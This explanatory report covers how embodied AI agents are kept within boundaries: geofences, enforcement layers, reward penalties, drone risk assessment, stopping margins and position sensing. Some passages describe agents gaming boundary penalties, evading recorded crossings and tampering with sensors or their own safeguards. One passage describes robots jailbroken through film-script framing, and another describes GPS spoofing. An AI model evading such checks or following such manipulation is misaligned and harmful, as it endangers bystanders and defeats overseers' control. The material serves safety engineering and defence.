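# Geofences, workspace limits and boundary penalties as containment for embodied AI agents

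## What it means to keep a robot inside a boundary

Containing an embodied AI agent means limiting where an AI-controlled machine may go and what it may do there. A delivery drone may be allowed to fly only over certain streets, a driverless taxi to carry passengers only in certain districts, and a factory robot to swing its arm only inside a marked cell. A geofence is a permitted or forbidden region stored as map coordinates, which software checks against the machine's estimated position. A workspace limit restricts where a robot's body, arm or tool may move. Operating conditions add the roads, weather, hours, speeds and tasks for which the machine is approved. A boundary penalty reduces a learning agent's reward when it crosses a boundary during training, which ideally leaves it with a tendency to stay inside.

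Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe embodied agents as combining traits of two older kinds of system. Classical industrial robots have bodies but mostly lack autonomy and reasoning, while software agents have some autonomy and reasoning but no body. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab called Convergent Robotics, prefer the term "physical AI" and define it more precisely. The device must have at least one actuator (a motor or other part that moves something) and act with some autonomy. Drones, driverless cars and automated production systems qualify, but a chatbot that persuades a person to act for it does not.

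### From the model to the motors

For decades, engineers built robots from separate modules for perception, planning and control. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes a shift since late 2023 towards robot foundation models, large networks that take an instruction in plain language ("tidy the kitchen") and produce movement commands.

Google DeepMind's current robot models show the path such a command takes. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that takes the user's request, observes the room and works out the steps. This model outputs only text, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026), so it cannot turn a motor and calls other software instead. Developers can offer it tools such as a navigation interface or a vision-language-action model, which converts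 images and language into motor control (Google, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). The version of the vision-language-action model that runs on the robot itself takes in text, camera images and the robot's readings of its own body, and returns actions as numbers (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, 2026). In many recent systems, these numbers come in short sequences called action chunks, which a low-level controller executes (*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, 2026). At the lowest level, a servo loop drives each joint.

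The lower stages run fast. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), under China's first national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on April 1, 2027, a humanoid must update its estimate of its own posture at least 200 times a second and compute whole-body motion within 20 milliseconds. Its joint servo loop should take no more than 1 millisecond. A robot moving at 3 m/s travels 6 cm in 20 milliseconds. If a planning model took a second to answer, the robot would travel 3 m, which is one reason for the lower stages to handle any check that must stop a robot at a boundary.

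Not every robot has all these stages. *Show-Harness* (2026) distinguishes designs in which a foundation model outputs low-level controls from designs in which it gives subgoals or spatial constraints to downstream controllers. The difference matters for containment because a separate program can read and reject a subgoal such as "go to the north gate". If the model turns pixels directly into joint commands, a checker has only those commands to work with and must predict where they will move the robot.

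In machine learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the agent improves its policy by trial and error: each action receives a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total. Later rewards usually count for less, so the algorithm maximises the expected sum of γ^t · r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. An episode is one run from start to finish. The agent's objective is whatever the trained policy in effect pursues, which may differ from both the reward the designer wrote down and what the designer wanted. Developers instead train many vision-language-action models to copy recordings of people steering a robot by remote control, and a penalty for crossing a boundary has no obvious place in that procedure unless a stage of reinforcement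 learning follows.

### A wall, an override and a penalty

Suppose several wheeled robots clear debris from a yard 100 m long and 60 m wide. People pass by outside, so the operator wants every robot to stay in the yard. Each robot has a top speed of 3 m/s and brakes at 1.5 m/s², so braking to a stop from full speed takes two seconds. It takes 0.3 s to react to a stop command, and its estimate of its position may be wrong by 0.5 m. Top speed, braking rate, reaction time and position error determine how far inside the boundary a robot must start to brake. The robots learn from a reward for debris removed from the yard.

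The operator could build a wall. A wall physically blocks the robot, so it works regardless of what the policy outputs. The operator doesn't have to assume anything about what the agent is trying to do or how well it understands its surroundings, but does have to assume that the robot cannot break the wall, climb it, open the gate or get somebody else to open it. This is easy to accept for a wheeled machine with a scoop, but harder for the robots that Parada describes, which can tie knots and seal a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand and so could presumably lift a latch.

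The operator could instead install an enforcement layer, meaning hardware or software separate from the agent that blocks or corrects its commands. In *Built for the Real World*, the American company Agility Robotics describes how it developed such a layer for Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. The third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but found that the robot fell over if communication with that controller failed. Later it put a dedicated safety computer on board, which steps in when the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision, and which can bring the robot to a controlled stop before the power goes off. Agility still did not consider this enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, so it kept every deployed robot behind physical barriers.

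An enforcement layer can reliably keep a robot inside a boundary only if four conditions hold. Every command must pass through the layer. Its sensors must be roughly right about where the robot is. A safe action must be available at every moment, which is simple for a wheeled robot that can halt but much harder for a robot that needs power to stay upright. And the agent must have no way to switch the layer off or feed it false readings.

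A boundary penalty depends on several conditions that a wall does not. Let λ be the penalty, G the extra reward an agent can earn by leaving the yard, and p the probability that the system records the crossing. An agent that maximises expected reward stays inside only if pλ is greater than G. Suppose λ = 100 and G = 5. If the sensors detect every crossing, the expected penalty is 100, twenty times the reward for leaving. If they detect one in twenty-five, the expected penalty is only 4, so the agent does better by leaving. Training with the penalty must also have produced a policy that stays inside, and that policy must behave the same way in a new yard.

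Parada reports that Google DeepMind's reasoning model can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. The model itself selects this stop, so it fails whenever the model's judgement fails. That makes it different from an enforcement layer, even though it looks just like an override from outside. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that a similar feature in the previous generation is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and the model card for the on-device version recommends adding low-level controllers that plan collision-free motion and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware.

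In AI safety more broadly, walls and overrides count as limits on capability because they restrict what an agent can do, whatever it is trying to achieve. Penalties are limits on motive, since they aim to change what the agent would do if nothing stopped it. Limits on capability tend to weaken as the agent becomes more able. A limit on motive could in principle hold for an agent of any ability, but it is hard to know whether an agent has one, because nobody can yet reliably determine a trained network's objective from its internals.

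### Why a robot crosses the line

A robot may leave the yard because of a fault, such as a failed brake or a motor jammed at full power. It may leave by mistake even when all its parts work, because it takes a shadow for the kerb or misjudges how far it will slide on wet ground. Or it may leave because leaving serves its objective. For example, the richest pile of debris may lie just outside the gate, or the quickest route to the skip may cut across the pavement. This requires neither malice nor a plan to escape, because an agent that learns by trial and error will find the shortcut if taking it earns more reward. It will also find ways round the rule that bring the benefits of leaving without triggering a recorded crossing.

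Perlo and colleagues list causes of accidental harm by embodied AI that fall fairly well into three groups: hardware malfunctions, lack of semantic understanding, and misspecified goals or misaligned behaviour. The Physical AI Safety Institute adds deliberate misuse. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) reports tests in which he and his colleagues manipulated AI-controlled robots using only text. The robots refused blunt orders such as "hit that person". When the researchers presented a request as dialogue for a film script, the refusals stopped, and a commercial robot dog identified crowds as good places for an explosive device. For someone designing a boundary, this kind of misuse is more like a bad objective than a mistake, because the attacker gives the robot a goal and the robot pursues it with its usual competence.

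A measure that works well against faults can fail badly against a robot that has learned to exploit gaps, because a faulty robot gets through a gap only by chance. Suppose the yard's gate is open for 36 seconds in every hour, or 1% of the time. A robot with jammed steering that happens to reach the gate will find it open about once in a hundred times. A robot whose policy has learned that debris outside earns reward can wait by the gate and get out within an hour, so the 1% figure applies only to the robot with jammed steering.

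Redundancy has a similar problem. If two position sensors each read wrongly one time in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together one time in a million. Independence is often a reasonable assumption about faults, though one power failure can take out both sensors. It is a poor assumption if an agent gets more reward when both sensors are wrong, because the agent will drift towards places where that happens, such as beside a metal shed that disturbs both signals. Alt and colleagues add that a robot with physical access to its own hardware could remove its guardrails or tamper with whatever measures its reward, which would make safety mechanisms mounted on the robot much harder to protect.

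How much weight to give this today is debatable. Alt and colleagues describe their list of larger risks as "our current intuitions" and give no example of a robot dismantling its own safeguards. The Physical AI Safety Institute notes that published robot foundation models typically succeed at 80% to 90% of tasks in controlled benchmarks, and that frontier AI systems would still find it easier to get people to do physical work than to control a robot. Most boundary crossings in the near future therefore seem likely to be faults and mistakes. The case for planning ahead is largely that a fence may stand for twenty years, while a software update can give the robots inside it a more capable model overnight.

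### The argument over cages

Barez criticizes older safety rules for assuming that machines are predictable. If engineers could map the path of a robotic arm, they could limit its risk with a cage or a laser tripwire. A robot that runs on a foundation model generates its plan on the spot, and Barez concludes that nobody can build a physical cage around it. He still proposes a kind of boundary, made up of no-entry zones that keep a robot's arms away from people. He also wants an emergency brake that works physically, so that safety does not depend "on the AI being right".

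The claim about cages seems overstated. Designing a full enclosure requires knowing the robot's strength and reach, but not predicting what it will do inside, and an enclosure is arguably most useful when that behaviour is hard to predict. Cages have become less practical because people now want robots to do work that can't be done behind a wall, such as helping patients on a ward.

Industry has moved the same way for commercial reasons. Axios' *Why robots need fences* reported in May 2025 that humanoids still worked in factory cages and robotaxis operated only in certain neighbourhoods. Elon Musk, who had once scoffed at Waymo for geofencing its cars, said that Tesla would geofence its own service in Austin. By September 2026 Agility had unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside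 People* (2026). Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, argued that no warehouse can take 150 robots if each needs its own 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure. If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet. Digit 5 instead uses sensors and AI algorithms to detect people, and it stops or sits down to avoid a collision. Claims Journal also reports that legged humanoids are still less predictable near people, and a bigger safety risk, than similar machines on wheels.

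The new arrangement keeps a boundary but draws it around the person, so that it moves when the person does. This has a drawback that Barez's proposal does not address. The zone exists only if something has detected the person, whereas a wall works even when no camera has. Digit 5 relies partly on AI for that detection. Alt and colleagues make the general point that a machine needs a readable representation of the physical world before it can check a property of that world, and that building one involves perception by AI systems that are not themselves safe. An emergency brake can be fully independent of the AI, but a no-entry zone probably cannot be independent of every model on board. It can still be independent of the model that plans the robot's actions, which is a substantial benefit.

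The other difficulty is that most manual work, as Alt and colleagues point out, consists of touching things, whereas safety for driverless cars centres on avoiding collisions. Existing rules aim to prevent collisions that exert critical force, so most applications that require contact still need fences or similar equipment. A robot that lifts a patient out of bed has to enter the zone that Barez would bar it from. For such work, the limit has to apply to speed or force instead of location. The new Chinese standards, for example, recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, a sixth of what the robots in the yard can reach.

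Most of the rules for robots outside cages have not been written. According to a proposal submitted to ISO, the international standards body, its standards for industrial robots, driverless trucks and service robots all leave out self-balancing robots in industry. ISO lists the resulting draft as still in committee, and it covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that research has been slow to adopt the key safety standards that do exist. The Xinhua reporters 周 and 张 (2026) wrote on December 2, in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, that China's industry ministry was opening a week of consultation on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including one on mechanical safety. Agility expects robots to reach shops, hospitals and eventually homes only after they have built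 up a safety record in factories.

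## Drawing the boundary and sizing its margin

### What the boundary covers

An instruction such as "stay in the yard" leaves most of the design unspecified. The operator first has to decide which machines it covers, and which parts of them. A position sensor locates a single point on the robot, so a scoop that reaches 0.8 m ahead of that point can hang over the pavement while the recorded position is still inside the yard. Anything that the robot carries or tows, or that breaks off it, raises the same problem. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Containment requirements*, drone operators who need medium or high containment must allow for rotors and propellers that fly off in a failure.

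The UK CAA's *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area* requires an applicant for a drone permit to give the region as latitude and longitude, either as a polygon or as a centre point with a radius. The applicant must also give a vertical limit, as height above the ground or altitude above sea level. These two measures give different limits on uneven land. Over a hilltop 80 m above sea level, a ceiling of 120 m above sea level leaves 40 m to fly in, while a ceiling of 120 m above the ground rises with the slope.

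Operating hours matter because the robots' surroundings change during the day. A pavement beside the yard may be empty at six in the morning and full of children at half past three. An operator who cannot make the robots safe beside a crowd can still run them when the pavement is empty.

The last choice is which operations to permit, since a limit on position doesn't restrict what a robot does inside the boundary. A robot arm can pass through the same point in its cell at 0.2 m/s or at 2 m/s, with a hundred times the kinetic energy at the higher speed. A workspace limit applies equally to an arm holding a sponge and an arm holding a knife. A drone hovering legally above a street may be delivering a parcel or filming through bedroom windows. A yard robot with a radio link could stay in the yard and message a delivery robot outside the gate to fetch the debris. A full boundary therefore also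 limits speed, force, tools, payload and communications, preferably in terms that a simple device can check, such as a torque limit or a short list of addresses that the robot's radio can reach.

The operator has to set the boundary, the speed limit and the payload together, because a faster or heavier machine needs more room to stop.

### Volumes and buffers for drones

Aviation has the most developed written method for containing a mobile machine. JARUS, a group in which national aviation regulators draft common guidance on drones, released version 2.5 of its method in May 2024 as *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body*. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, adopted a version in September 2025 in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947*. SORA applies to the middle of the EU's three risk categories for drones. Its target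 is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, which EASA chose so that drones pose no greater risk to bystanders than manned aircraft do.

The operator works through ten steps. Early steps use the drone's size, its speed and the population density to score the risk to people below. They also score the risk of meeting other aircraft. Together, the two scores determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI, which represents how confident everyone needs to be that the flight will stay under control. Step 8 then determines how strong the containment must be.

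SORA divides the space into nested regions:

- The flight geography is where the drone flies in normal operation. It can be a corridor along each route, one large volume or several separate ones.
- The contingency volume surrounds the flight geography. A drone that enters it is in an abnormal situation, and the crew must bring it back or land it safely. The flight geography and the contingency volume together make up the operational volume.
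- The ground risk buffer is a strip of land around the footprint of the contingency volume. A drone that leaves the operational volume should come down here.
- The adjacent ground area lies beyond the buffer. A drone might crash here if it flies away out of control, and the operator may not plan any flights over it.

The adjacent area extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at maximum speed, but no less than 5 km and no more than 35 km. For a drone with a top speed of 30 m/s, that is 5.4 km. A drone with a top speed of 20 m/s would cover 3.6 km, so the operator uses the 5 km minimum.

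The operator then calculates the average population density of that area. EASA explains that it uses the average rather than the maximum because it assumes a runaway drone flies in a random direction for a random time. This assumption is reasonable for a jammed control surface, but it fits badly when a drone leaves because its objective draws it to a particular place, and SORA's containment step makes no allowance for that case. Suppose 1% of the adjacent area is a town centre with 50,000 people per square kilometre, and the rest is farmland with 100. The average is about 600. A delivery drone trained to associate customers with reward would head for the town, where the density is more than 80 times the figure in the risk assessment.

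A human operator could game the assessment by extending the operational volume over empty fields they don't intend to use, which would shift the adjacent area and make its average look better. EASA tells operators not to do this, and JARUS tells authorities to watch for it.

### The 1:1 rule

The default width of the ground risk buffer equals the maximum height of the operational volume. A drone that may fly up to 60 m therefore needs a buffer 60 m wide. Regulators call this the 1:1 rule, and it is equivalent to assuming that a failing drone descends at 45 degrees or steeper.

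If a drone loses all power at height h while moving horizontally at speed v, and air resistance is negligible, it lands v·√(2h/g) further on, where g is 9.8 m/s². A fall from 60 m takes 3.5 seconds, so the drone lands 35 m away at 10 m/s, inside a 60 m buffer, but 70 m away at 20 m/s, outside it. A buffer as wide as the drone's height therefore contains a free fall only up to a speed of √(gh/2), which is about 17 m/s from 60 m and 7 m/s from 10 m, so it gives the least protection against drones that fly low and fast. Air resistance shortens the distance in real falls, so these limits are cautious.

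The UK CAA accepts a buffer narrower than 1:1 for a rotary-wing drone if the operator's ballistic calculation supports it. It also warns that 1:1 may be too little for fixed-wing drones and drones with parachutes, and may require glide calculations or flight tests for them. At a height of 60 m, a 1:1 buffer is 60 m wide. From that height, a fixed-wing drone that glides 10 m forward for every metre it drops could travel 600 m, and a drone descending under a parachute at 5 m/s in a 10 m/s wind would drift 120 m.

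### What low, medium and high robustness require

SORA grades containment by its robustness, which combines integrity (how well the measure reduces the risk) with assurance (how good the evidence for that is). The lower of the two grades counts, so a device with high integrity but low assurance rates as low. In the EU's general scheme, an operator can meet the low level of assurance by declaring that the device works. Medium assurance normally requires evidence, and high assurance requires the authority or a body it designates to verify the claim. For containment, however, the British regulator assesses evidence at all three levels.

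The British text sets these criteria for integrity:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the operational volume | No probable single failure causes an exit, or the probability is below 10⁻³ per flight hour | Same as low | No remote single failure causes an exit, or the probability is below 10⁻⁴ per flight hour |
| Once outside | The flight must begin to end immediately | Same as low | Same as low |
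| Width of the buffer | At least 1:1, unless the operator justifies less | Must also reflect probable failures, weather, the drone's performance and its behaviour when a containment device triggers | Same as medium |
| Leaving the buffer | No requirement | No single failure may carry the drone beyond it | Same as medium |

Engineers expect a "probable" failure to happen at least once in the life of a single drone. A "remote" failure is unlikely in the life of any one drone but will probably happen several times across all drones of that type.

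The numerical limits allow more exits than they may seem to. A fleet of 100 drones that each fly 1,000 hours a year flies 100,000 hours in total, so a limit of 10⁻³ exits per flight hour would permit up to 100 exits a year, and 10⁻⁴ would permit up to 10. Operators can instead pass the single-failure test, which doesn't require them to estimate a rate. This is useful because researchers disagree about how often drones fly away.

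The requirement on the buffer is stricter because it covers any single failure, however unlikely. Operators can meet it with, for example, an independent flight termination system or a tether. If software errors could directly send the drone past the buffer, operators must also develop that software to a standard the regulator accepts. This looks hard to do for a large neural network that nobody specified line by line, so the practical answer is probably to keep the network out of that part of the system. It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a failure. If a trained policy flies the drone out of bounds because doing so earns reward, every component has worked as built, and a part-by-part analysis could easily miss the problem.

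The grade a flight needs depends on the drone's size and speed, its SAIL, and how many people are nearby. For a drone up to 3 m across at SAIL I or II, with an adjacent area where buildings would shelter most people, low robustness is enough if the area averages under 5,000 people per square kilometre and no outdoor gathering within 1 km exceeds 40,000. If 60,000 people fill an open-air stadium nearby, the same flight needs high robustness. If the gathering exceeds 400,000, the flight falls outside the method. Operators must have a procedure for finding out about scheduled events because an event can change the required grade even when the drone and its coordinates stay the same.

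At levels V and VI, low robustness is enough for this drone even beside the largest crowd, because operators at those levels have already had to give much stronger evidence that the drone will stay under control.

High-robustness containment may also require a wider buffer, which covers more people and so may raise the ground risk score from the early steps. The operator then has to redo the assessment or shrink the operational volume to make room for the buffer.

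### The margin for a robot in the yard

JARUS wants the edge of the flight geography to include margins for deviation from the planned path, map errors and system delays. EASA puts the allowance for such errors at the outer limit of the contingency volume instead. A ground robot needs the same kind of allowance, which is easy to calculate for the robots that clear debris from the 100 m by 60 m yard.

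Suppose a robot drives straight at the boundary at speed v. After the stop command, it continues at full speed for the reaction time τ and covers a distance vτ. It then brakes at a constant rate a, which takes a further v²/(2a). Its true position may also be closer to the line than its estimate by the position error e. The margin m is the sum:

m = vτ + v²/(2a) + e

With the yard robots' figures (3 m/s, 0.3 s, 1.5 m/s² and 0.5 m), this gives a margin of 0.9 + 3.0 + 0.5 = 4.4 m. Taking 4.4 m off every side leaves a rectangle of 91.2 m by 51.2 m, or about 78% of the yard, in which the robots can drive at full speed.

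A lower speed limit recovers much of the lost ground:

| Top speed | Delay distance | Braking distance | Position error | Margin | Share of yard usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m/s | 0.90 m | 3.00 m | 0.50 m | 4.40 m | 78% |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.60 m | 1.33 m | 0.50 m | 2.43 m | 87% |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.33 m | 0.50 m | 1.13 m | 94% |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.08 m | 0.50 m | 0.73 m | 96% |

Each further cut in speed reduces the margin by less, because braking distance falls with the square of the speed while the position error stays the same. At 0.5 m/s, position error makes up about two thirds of the margin, so a better position sensor would help more than driving even slower. A slower robot also takes longer to cross the length of the yard, 100 seconds at 1 m/s compared with 33 seconds at 3 m/s.

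A better arrangement is to let the speed limit depend on the distance to the boundary. Solving the formula for speed gives the fastest safe speed at a distance d from the line:

v = √(a²τ² + 2a(d − e)) − aτ

A yard robot may drive at up to about 1.7 m/s when it is 2 m from the boundary, and up to about 0.85 m/s at 1 m. It must stop when its estimated position is 0.5 m from the line. The robots can now use about 97% of the yard and still drive at 3 m/s in the middle. But the system that enforces the boundary has to check speed as well as position, and robots work slowly near the edge.

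All these figures depend on the formula's assumptions. If wet ground halves the braking rate, the braking distance doubles to 6 m. The margin should then be 7.4 m, and a robot still using 4.4 m could stop 3 m outside the yard. A full scoop or a downhill slope also lengthens the braking distance. If the position sensor sits 0.8 m behind the tip of the scoop, the margin needs another 0.8 m.

The margin is also sufficient only if the brakes work. If they failed and the motor cut out, rolling resistance alone would slow the robot at 0.2 m/s², and it would coast for 22.5 m. A margin wide enough for that, with delay and position error added, would leave only about a tenth of the yard usable. In SORA's terms, the 4.4 m margin serves as the contingency volume, and the yard has no ground risk buffer because people are walking just beyond the line. The operator would do better to fit a second, independent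 brake or put up a wall.

### Operating conditions for driverless cars

A driverless car's boundary is set by conditions such as road type and weather as well as by location. The industry calls the full set of conditions the car's operational design domain, and the car has to meet all of them at once. If a company approves its cars for one district, on roads with limits up to 50 km/h, in daylight and without snow, a car in the middle of that district is outside its boundary when it starts to snow. Waymo has at times kept its cars off freeways that run through the area it serves.

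Such conditions apply to drones too. One of EASA's safety objectives calls for environmental conditions that are "defined and measurable". Measurability is the harder requirement, because a rule against driving in heavy rain only works as a boundary once somebody has chosen a rainfall rate and fitted a sensor that can measure it.

The main difference from a geofence is that a car can leave its operating conditions without moving, for example when snow begins to fall. It can't fix this by turning round, as a robot at the edge of a yard can. It needs an action that remains safe after conditions have changed, usually pulling over and stopping somewhere out of traffic. In a tunnel or on a bridge with no hard shoulder, there may be nowhere suitable within reach.

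Margins for conditions are therefore often measured in time. If a robotaxi company may operate until 22:00 and its longest trip takes 40 minutes, it should stop accepting long trips at 21:20, and earlier if traffic is bad. For weather, the margin is the time between the first reliable warning and when the car can no longer drive safely, and it has to be longer than the drive to the nearest safe stopping place. A fleet could need a wide margin for fog, which may appear without warning, and almost none for darkness, because sunset is predictable to the minute.

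Conditions have one advantage over coordinates: they carry over to new places. Similarly, EASA may grant a drone operator a generic authorisation that is not tied to one site if the operator shows it can correctly draw volumes, buffers and adjacent areas. The regulator then approves a procedure for drawing boundaries, and an error in that procedure will repeat at every site where the operator uses it.

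### Area and time limits for autonomous weapons

Proposals for regulating autonomous weapons include limits on time as well as area. The International Committee of the Red Cross makes the most detailed argument for combining them in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The paper covers weapons that select targets and apply force without human intervention after a person activates them. Such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a military vehicle. The person who activates it therefore doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

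The laws of war require people to judge whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC concludes that a commander must therefore assess in advance every strike an autonomous weapon could make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes during that time. A commander can do this only if there are few possible outcomes, so the ICRC wants binding limits on duration, geographic scope, scale and types of target. It would also confine the weapons to places without civilians, require effective supervision and a means of deactivation, and ban any that are unpredictable or that target people.

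The effects of area and duration multiply. Suppose one weapon is active for one hour over 1 km² and another for ten hours over 100 km². If vehicles that match the profile turn up at a steady rate per square kilometre, the second weapon's commander has to vouch for a thousand times as many encounters, based on information that is up to ten hours old.

Landmines, which the ICRC counts as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, show that limiting a system's position doesn't by itself make it safe. A mine stays where soldiers buried it, so it would never breach a geofence, but it can still kill a farmer long after the war has ended. Many states first restricted anti-personnel mines and eventually banned them.

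Militaries already limit most autonomous weapons in practice, according to the ICRC. They typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in areas where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. The ICRC worries that these constraints are loosening.

States have drafted similar limits in a United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, the GGE on LAWS. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), as it stood on 18 December, lists limits on duration, geographical scope, types of target and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself. It would also confine the weapons to "a defined perimeter" and restrict them to military objects. Capping the number of engagements is a useful addition because it bounds the damage even if the weapon picks its targets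 badly. Another clause would keep a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. Otherwise, a weapon that learns could in effect redraw its own perimeter. But under the draft, states only "should" take these measures, and the group treated every clause as provisional until it had agreed on the whole text.

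The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines how the report describes the weapons it covers and raises a question that also arises for the yard, which is what machines to include. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. That would exclude a weather station supplying data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final report refers more loosely to components "operating together". In a network, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third system fire, and these roles can change during the fight. Sari argues that it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination makes up the weapon. The group's chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old. If Sari is right, a perimeter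 is hard to draw because part of the weapon may be a sensor hundreds of kilometres away.

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The review conference in Geneva nevertheless ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference works by consensus, and the opponents included the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

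The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it binds them. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. So for at least the next two years, each state's interpretation of existing law and the habits of its armed forces will mostly determine how large an area an autonomous weapon may cover, and for how long.

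## Knowing where the machine and the boundary are

The 4.4 m margin for the yard robots includes only 0.5 m for position error. An ordinary satellite receiver can easily be off by 5 m, which would raise the margin to 0.9 + 3.0 + 5.0 = 8.9 m. The area in which the robots can drive at full speed would then shrink from 78% of the yard to about 58%, or 82.2 m by 42.2 m. Driving slowly would recover some of this area, but even at a crawl the robots would have to stay 5 m from the line and could use at most 75% of the yard.

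### How a machine estimates its position

In satellite positioning systems such as GPS, each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and the receiver converts the delay of each signal into a distance. The receiver needs three satellites to fix its position and a fourth to work out the error in its own clock. The signals travel 30 cm in a nanosecond, so tiny timing errors matter, and a cheap receiver under an open sky is typically a few metres out. A second receiver at a surveyed point nearby can measure most of the error that the two share and send corrections by radio. The most precise version, real-time kinematic positioning, cuts the error to a few centimetres.

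Both kinds of receiver need a clear view of the sky. A building can block the direct signal from a satellite while the building opposite reflects the same signal to the receiver by a longer path. The receiver then overestimates its distance from the satellite, and among tall buildings its computed position can be wrong by tens of metres.

Many robot lawnmowers use a buried wire instead. An alternating current runs through the wire, and a coil in the mower picks up the magnetic field, which flips direction as the coil crosses. The field's direction shows which side of the wire the mower is on, to within several centimetres, but not where it is on the lawn. A yard robot that reacted only on crossing the wire would still need 3.9 m to stop, so the operator would have to bury the wire about 4 m inside the boundary. The main advantage of a wire is that if someone cuts it, the field disappears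 and the mower stops.

A laser scanner measures the distance to surrounding surfaces by timing reflected light. Software then searches for the position where those measurements best match a stored map, and it can do the same with landmarks in camera images. Among buildings the error is often around 10 cm. On open ground there is little to match, and repetitive surroundings are worse, because a scan from beside one warehouse rack may fit the next rack equally well. Maps also go out of date. If the yard's map includes the heaps of debris, the robots would remove their own landmarks as they work.

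Wheel counters and inertial sensors track how far a machine has moved between position fixes, but their errors accumulate. An accelerometer that reads 0.01 m/s² too high produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 m after a minute.

| Method | Typical error | Common causes of failure | Does the machine notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | A few metres in the open | Blocked, reflected or false signals | Usually if signals vanish, often not if they are reflected or false |
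| Satellite receiver with local corrections | A few centimetres | The same, and loss of the radio link | The same, and it notices loss of the link |
| Buried wire | Several centimetres | Cut wire, power failure | Yes |
| Laser or camera matched to a map | Around 10 cm | Fog, snow, bare or repetitive surroundings, stale map | If the match is poor, but not if it fits well in the wrong place |
| Wheel counters and inertial sensors | Grows with distance or time | Wheel slip, sensor bias | Rarely, without another sensor |

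### Jamming and false signals

Satellite signals are so weak when they reach the ground that a small transmitter nearby can drown them out. This jamming is easy to detect because it leaves the receiver without a position. Spoofing is more dangerous because it lets an attacker choose the position the receiver computes, by broadcasting imitation signals slightly stronger than the real ones.

If a spoofer suddenly shifted a yard robot's computed position by 10 m, the robot could check the new position against its wheel counters and reject it. A shift of 3 cm per second would be much harder to detect, because wheel counters accurate to 1% may be off by that much for every second of driving at 3 m/s. After about five and a half minutes, the robot would be 10 m from where its software placed it.

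Galileo, the European satellite system, now adds a cryptographic signature to its navigation data, which makes the data much harder to forge. The signature doesn't stop an attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them late. A laser scan matched to a map is a better cross-check, because its error doesn't build up and a false satellite signal can't affect it. Forging and rebroadcasting signals are attacks by outsiders, but an agent that earns reward outside the boundary could also learn to corrupt the map or the sensors.

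### When the estimate gets worse

Suppose a robot keeps the 4.4 m margin, but its position error has grown to 5 m without any warning. It drives towards the boundary at full speed and gets the stop command when its software places it 4.4 m inside. If the whole error lies in the direction of travel, the robot is already 0.6 m outside. It stops 4.5 m beyond the boundary, on the pavement, but its log shows it stopping half a metre inside.

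To prevent this, the margin has to grow with the error. Aircraft navigation has a standard method for something similar. The receiver continuously calculates a protection level, a distance that its true error should exceed only very rarely. It compares this with an alert limit, the largest error the manoeuvre can tolerate, and warns the crew if the protection level is higher. The receiver needs more than four satellites to detect a faulty signal, because four give a single answer with nothing to check it against. With a fifth, it can detect that the signals disagree, and with a sixth, it can identify the bad one.

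A yard robot could use its current protection level in the speed formula instead of the fixed 0.5 m. At 6 m from the line, it may normally drive at full speed. If its protection level rises to 5 m, it must slow to about 1.3 m/s there and stop anywhere within 5 m of the line. It can keep driving for a while after a satellite drops out, because good wheel counters would add only about half a metre of error over the next 50 m. When that allowance runs out, it should halt and call a person, because driving back towards the middle of the yard would mean relying on the position estimate that has just failed. A drone can't just halt in the air, so it needs a second positioning method good enough for landing.

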